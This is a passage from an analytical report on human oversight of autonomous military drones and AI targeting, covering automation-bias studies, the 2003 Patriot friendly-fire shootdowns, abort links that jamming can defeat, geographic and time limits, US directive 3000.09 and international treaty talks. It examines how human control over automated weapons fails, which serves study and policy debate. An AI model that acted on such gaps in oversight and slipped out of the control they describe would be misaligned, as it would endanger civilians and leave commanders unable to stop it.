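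Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. The gap remained after the model allowed for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove this, and the public took the test three years before the cadets.

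The two experiments probably produced such different results partly because people in the easier aircraft rounds could check the picture against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. Operators are better able to reject bad advice when they can examine the evidence, but rejecting it also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

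Experience with the real task also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work.

People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down. In the experiment, cadets and the public both appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is a doubtful measure of distrust because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The number of trials is about what one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice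 were counted.

### Fading attention and hurried approval

An operator may miss a problem after a long uneventful period. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people detected fewer brief signals as a watch went on. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Mackworth found a marked decline within the first half-hour.

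Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked twelve people to supervise an autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge its actions after waits of 8 to 92 seconds. Longer waits slowed their reactions, though the difference between the shortest and longest works out at only about a quarter of a second. Accuracy averaged 90 per cent and showed no clear decline. But the researchers left out the trials that would worry a drone commander most, those with no response, which made up about a tenth of the total.

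Fatigue may affect an operator's judgement before it affects the number of targets found. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 36 active-duty personnel searched sonar images over more than 24 hours without sleep, while software highlighted possible threats on the seabed. They correctly identified about 79 per cent of the main targets when rested and 78 per cent at the end, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less.

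The average time to finish the sonar task also dropped from 103 to 73 minutes, which could reflect practice as well as haste. The highlighting made almost no difference to rested participants, who found 79.4 per cent of targets with it and 78.7 per cent without. A commander therefore shouldn't assume that automatic cues improve detection, or that a tired operator who sounds certain is right.

Even an alert operator can have too little time to judge. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in an active conflict took as little as 20 seconds to approve an AI-generated target, and used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues dispute early reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, had only seconds to decide. They think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right,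 the crucial decision was the commanders' choice of that level, and giving operators more time per target might not have prevented errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. But an operator still needs enough time to check each request. If a proper check takes 90 seconds and requests arrive every 20, one person can check at most two requests in nine. The others will have to wait, or the operator will approve or reject them without a proper check.

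### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Several of these problems occurred together during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly and that batteries shared too little information with other air defences. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software.

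That approach was designed for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Misidentifying one friendly flight in 20,000 as a threat would have led to about two shootdowns. Yet friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the US Army Research Laboratory. As with maintenance alarms, even a very low error rate can make a large share of alarms false when real threats are rare.

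The second shootdown happened despite a safeguard added after the first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. With no enemy missile to find, the interceptor's own sensor locked on to the F/A-18.

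The crew could have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades and warned about its automatic mode in 1992, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

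The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley says this tighter control effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

### How far the safeguards can help

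A boundary stored on the drone works without a radio link. The human-drawn map in Amir's report on the Swedish drone may have served partly as a boundary, but one success doesn't show how reliable such a limit is. A geographic limit fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong, while a time limit needs only a working clock. A boat that travels at 30 km/h and must stop ten minutes after its last contact can go no more than 5 km under power in that time, even with faulty navigation.

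Approving each target separately gives an operator a chance to catch one bad choice among twenty. But at 30 seconds per target, the twentieth approval comes after ten minutes, and by then the first target may have moved. Approving the whole group at once is much faster, but a mistake could affect every target. The Florida test used separate approvals for three stationary targets, so it doesn't show whether an operator could carefully approve twenty moving ones.

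An abort command depends on the link. If each of 20 drones has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving the command immediately, the chance that all of them receive it immediately is only 36 per cent. Under jamming, perhaps none would receive it. Alternatively, permission could expire unless the operator renews it. This would stop a drone that loses contact, but it would also let an enemy halt the mission by jamming. Even with a working link, someone has to realise in time that an abort is necessary, as the F/A-18 case shows.

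Staged testing has revealed faults, including those in the YFQ-42A and the Navy's boats, before the vehicles were used in combat. The tests also need to cover human control. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software-buying procedure to a hypothetical targeting system. It found no fixed step for verifying, before the project moved from planning into execution, that meaningful human oversight was technically possible.

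Displays can help by showing uncertainty, as the orchestrator guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires. A warning also has to make clear what the operator needs to do. At Kanoya, a loud beep sounded, a red warning appeared and the camera view changed. The crew saw that the aircraft was taking off again but did not realise that its lost-link software was flying it. A message that the aircraft was at full power while the pilot's throttle was at idle might have been more useful.

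Some evidence suggests that trained users respond to information about reliability. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they learned that their adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether an honest reliability label would lead to better decisions.

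Logs are most useful after an accident. The US Air Force investigators could reconstruct the Kanoya crash second by second, although the manufacturer never worked out how the link came back. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot. Forces should also review logs from ordinary flights. The Kanoya crew had link problems every day, so its earlier flights probably contained several harmless warnings.

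## Deciding who may authorise force and who answers for it

Logs can help investigators reconstruct what a group of drones did in an attack. Whether the attack was lawful, and who should answer for it if it wasn't, depends on the law of armed conflict, which is the set of treaties and customs that limit how armed forces fight.

### What the law requires of an attack

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce the danger to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The First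 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these rules most fully. The United States never ratified it, but the basic rules bind every state as customary law.

The legal duties in an attack fall on the people who plan, order and carry it out. A drone can't have legal duties, so if its software picks the target, someone must have made sure beforehand that its choices would be lawful.

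Verifying targets is harder when one order covers many of them. Suppose an order sends drones against 20 vehicles, and the software identifies each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The law doesn't demand certainty, but an operator who has time to check all 20 vehicles and checks only two has not done everything feasible to verify them.

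The proportionality of an attack can change while it is under way. Suppose a force can stop an enemy advance by destroying any one of three bridges. Once one is destroyed, destroying the other two achieves little, so civilian harm that was acceptable a minute earlier may now be excessive. If the drones strike all three at the same time, nobody can reconsider the other two strikes.

A human check also depends on current information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility. An operator who checks the software's choice of target against the same outdated data will approve the same mistake.

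### An approval that goes out of date

Suppose an operator approves an attack on six army trucks on an almost empty road and sends one drone to each. The drones are ten minutes away. A civilian car might be passing when a drone strikes, so the operator expects 0.1 civilian casualties per truck, or 0.6 in total. Six minutes later, two of the trucks pull into a crowded market, where each strike would harm about five civilians. The other four trucks drive on.

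All six trucks are still lawful targets, but the expected civilian harm has risen from 0.6 to 10.4 casualties, 10 of them from the two trucks in the market. Calling off the drones sent against those two would spare a third of the targets and remove 96 per cent of the expected harm, so it would be wrong to judge the attack only by its average. The 1977 treaty also forbids attackers to bombard a town as if several clearly separate military targets in it were one. The drafters had the area bombing of cities in mind, but the rule would also cover a drone order that treated the whole town as the target.

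The law gives no formula for weighing destroyed trucks against civilian casualties, so someone has to judge whether ten casualties would be excessive. If the trucks are likely to leave the market within half an hour, the operator should wait, because striking them later may achieve the same result with much less danger to civilians.

If the link has dropped, the outcome depends on limits that people set in advance. A 15-minute time limit wouldn't help, because the drones arrive after ten minutes. A boundary around the road would stop the two drones, but a wider one that includes the market would not, because a boundary doesn't show who is inside it. The order should therefore also state when approval lapses, for example if a truck stops or comes within 200 metres of a building.

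If the attack kills people in the market, who should answer for it depends on which human decision went wrong:

| What happened | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The operator saw the market and let the drones continue | The operator, and any superior who ordered it |
| The operator had too many drones to notice the market | The commander who set the workload |
| The drones lost contact and continued as programmed | The people who chose that behaviour and the commander who accepted it |
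| The software ignored a boundary | The people who tested and approved it, if they should have found the fault |

War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a series of small mistakes by different people may leave nobody criminally liable. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a software fault isn't a subordinate's crime. Even if nobody is convicted, the state is still responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation.

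A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That doesn't settle how to divide blame between the operator and their commanders. The operator is the easiest to identify, and may take the blame for following bad training, as Hawley thought happened after the second Patriot shootdown.

### US policy in Directive 3000.09

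The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

The official who spoke to NOTUS claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This claim is stronger than the directive's text, which includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

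The Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the acquisition chief. A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. The directive defines them as weapons meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system in the Florida test probably qualifies, because the operator reportedly clicked on each target. A weapon ordered to destroy "the armoured vehicles in that valley" is harder to classify. If the operator can see six vehicles and means those six, they are a specific group. If the software has to find the vehicles and decide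 which ones count, it is selecting the targets, and the weapon should go through the review.

The review also exempts some defensive weapons that select targets under an operator's supervision. They may protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, but only against objects such as missiles, not people. The three officials would therefore not have to approve a group of drone boats that shoots down incoming missiles under one person's supervision, though ordinary purchasing rules and a legal review would still apply.

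The directive does not cover unarmed drones, even if another unit attacks what they find. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but the definition would need careful wording. If it covered every program that contributes to an attack, it could include mapping and maintenance software, and reviewers would have less time for the dangerous cases.

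The directive's testing rules address several of the failures described earlier. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Displays must show trained operators what they need to do, what the system will do and what state it is in. The services must certify that operators have the training to use their judgement.

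Outsiders can't easily tell how well the senior review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. The Pentagon can also waive the review when a military need is urgent. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* addresses notification of these waivers, but notifying lawmakers doesn't necessarily inform the public.

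### The order to rewrite the directive

The latest public version of the directive dates from January 2023, when an official quoted by the U.S. Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change" to the 2012 original. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, and it is unclear whether it has issued one privately.

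The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't settle who answers for an unlawful strike.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a US weapon into hitting an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week after writing the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office hadn't replied.

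Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it fields, but thought Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law. A Senate defence bill, as it stood in June, would have done this in part by barring the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also have required reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. The bill didn't explain what such judgement would involve, so the reporting requirement may have been more useful in practice than the standard.

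*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also recommends that Congress put the revised directive into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, pointed out that fixed rules are difficult because a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Congress could fix in law the duties that shouldn't change, such as reporting incidents, and leave technical definitions to the yearly reviews.

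### British and Chinese policy

British policy uses stronger words than the American directive. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes one British document that requires "appropriate human oversight" and another that refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" suggests an ability to change what happens, whereas "judgement" could end once the order is given. But "context-appropriate" gives British commanders much the same flexibility as "appropriate" gives American ones. In the convoy case, either standard could permit one approval for six trucks, and neither specifies when that approval expires.

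In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Australia didn't join them, although it flies drone swarms alongside British troops.

China has said it supports banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the same expert group, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A swarm with a working abort command would lack at least one of these features, so China could support a ban on weapons with all five and still build highly autonomous swarms like Atlas.

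### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2026 it adopted a report on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of what followed.

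At the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own midweek count of supporters.

Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and the proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text no longer mentioned negotiation or prohibitions, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an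 instrument".

That instrument could still become a binding protocol, but either country could veto it. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition. In Løvold's account, though, Russia was the one that refused the word "negotiate" at the end.

Supporters could now write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

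Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same week. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's own account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

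Those phrases could mean different things. A person who orders a swarm to attack and then leaves has been involved in the decision but isn't controlling the drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding may still make later talks easier, but for now nobody could show that either country had broken it.

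### Whether new rules are needed

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. Under the treaty, other autonomous weapons could attack only military objects, within limits on area, time and scale, and generally where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise them and step in. Those limits would probably allow an attack on the convoy on the empty road but not in the market. Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty with bans and a duty to keep human control.

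The best argument against a ban is that it could rule out a weapon that does less harm than its alternative. A well-designed drone can turn away from a crowded market, unlike an artillery shell. A treaty would also restrain the states that obey it more than those that don't. The case against a ban on all autonomous weapons is stronger than the case against the Red Cross's proposed limits, which would still let drones attack tanks away from civilians.

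The United States has argued that existing law, with careful testing, is enough. That law already binds every state and applies to new weapons without a definition of autonomy. A flexible standard also suits different tasks, since shooting down a missile at sea needs less human judgement than attacking a truck in a town. But the public can't check tests that the Pentagon won't discuss, and a weapon that passes every test can still meet a situation the testers never imagined. Reporting incidents to an independent body would address part of this objection without a new treaty.

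Supporters of more autonomy also argue that war is becoming too fast for a person to approve each target. If 30 missiles arrive over one minute, an operator has two seconds for each. The limits on how many drones one person can supervise apply here too, because a hurried operator may approve targets without properly assessing them.

This argument is convincing for defence against missiles, where the targets are objects and delay can be fatal. It is weaker for a planned attack, because the attacker chooses when to start and how many drones to send. If an operator needs 90 seconds to check each target and has ten minutes, the force can send the drones against six targets instead of 30. The force may lose a military opportunity, but the law already expects attackers to accept some such losses to protect civilians. A commander can also approve a narrow class of targets in an empty area for a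 few minutes, which is faster than separate approvals and safer than an open-ended order.

### When few people can refuse

An army normally needs many people to carry out an order, and some may refuse if it is plainly unlawful. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autonomous weapons could remove this protection, because one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei accepts that such weapons could help defend democracies, but fears that a government could also turn them on its own people.

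Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 drones, and any pilot has a 5 per cent chance of refusing it. If 100 pilots decide independently, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one refuses, compared with 5 per cent for a single operator controlling all 100 drones. On average 95 drones fly in both cases, so one refusal among 100 pilots may not stop the attack. But it can warn the other 99 and makes the order much harder to keep secret.

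Command chains and access controls could preserve some of this protection. A force could require separate people to approve the mission, release the weapons and unlock the software, and send a record to an inspector outside the unit. If three people must agree and each has the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses rises to about 14 per cent. That is still far below 99.4 per cent, and it falls if a leader picks all three for their loyalty. Swarms also need people to launch, arm and repair them, though a technician changing batteries may not know what the swarm has been ordered to do.

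Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent. The rule that two people must act together to launch a US missile guards mainly against a launch the president hasn't ordered, and does much less to stop a bad order from the president.

Companies could also refuse to let a military use their software, but US policy now discourages this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that a company can lose business by refusing. The June memorandum goes further by requiring government agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without approval.

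That rule makes sense because a company that switched off a system in battle could get soldiers killed, and nobody elected its executives. But if companies can't refuse, more depends on the officers, courts and lawmakers who have the power to do so.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is bringing its drone work under one headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026) describes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* as a way to adopt drones and robots faster across all the services. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

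A one-page memo, dated 30 November and made public in December, sets the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the main dates as 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the team setting up the command, wrote the memo. They planned to consult Congress by the end of December on powers to buy equipment and other "service-like authorities".

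A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress doesn't provide it, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary can delegate only powers the office already has, but doing so could let much of the work begin without an act of Congress.

The reported parts of the memo do not change who may authorise an attack. They also leave unclear whether the command would direct drone operations itself or mainly supply trained units to other commanders. Under the 2023 directive, the head of the command would have to use each weapon within the limits of that weapon's approval, like any other combatant commander.

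That duty could conflict with the command's purpose. Hegseth wants troops and engineers to adapt drones quickly, while the directive requires new approvals when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially. If engineers update a swarm's software every week, someone has to decide each time whether the change is substantial. An official whose main task is to field drones quickly has a reason to decide that it isn't, so someone outside the command should make that decision.
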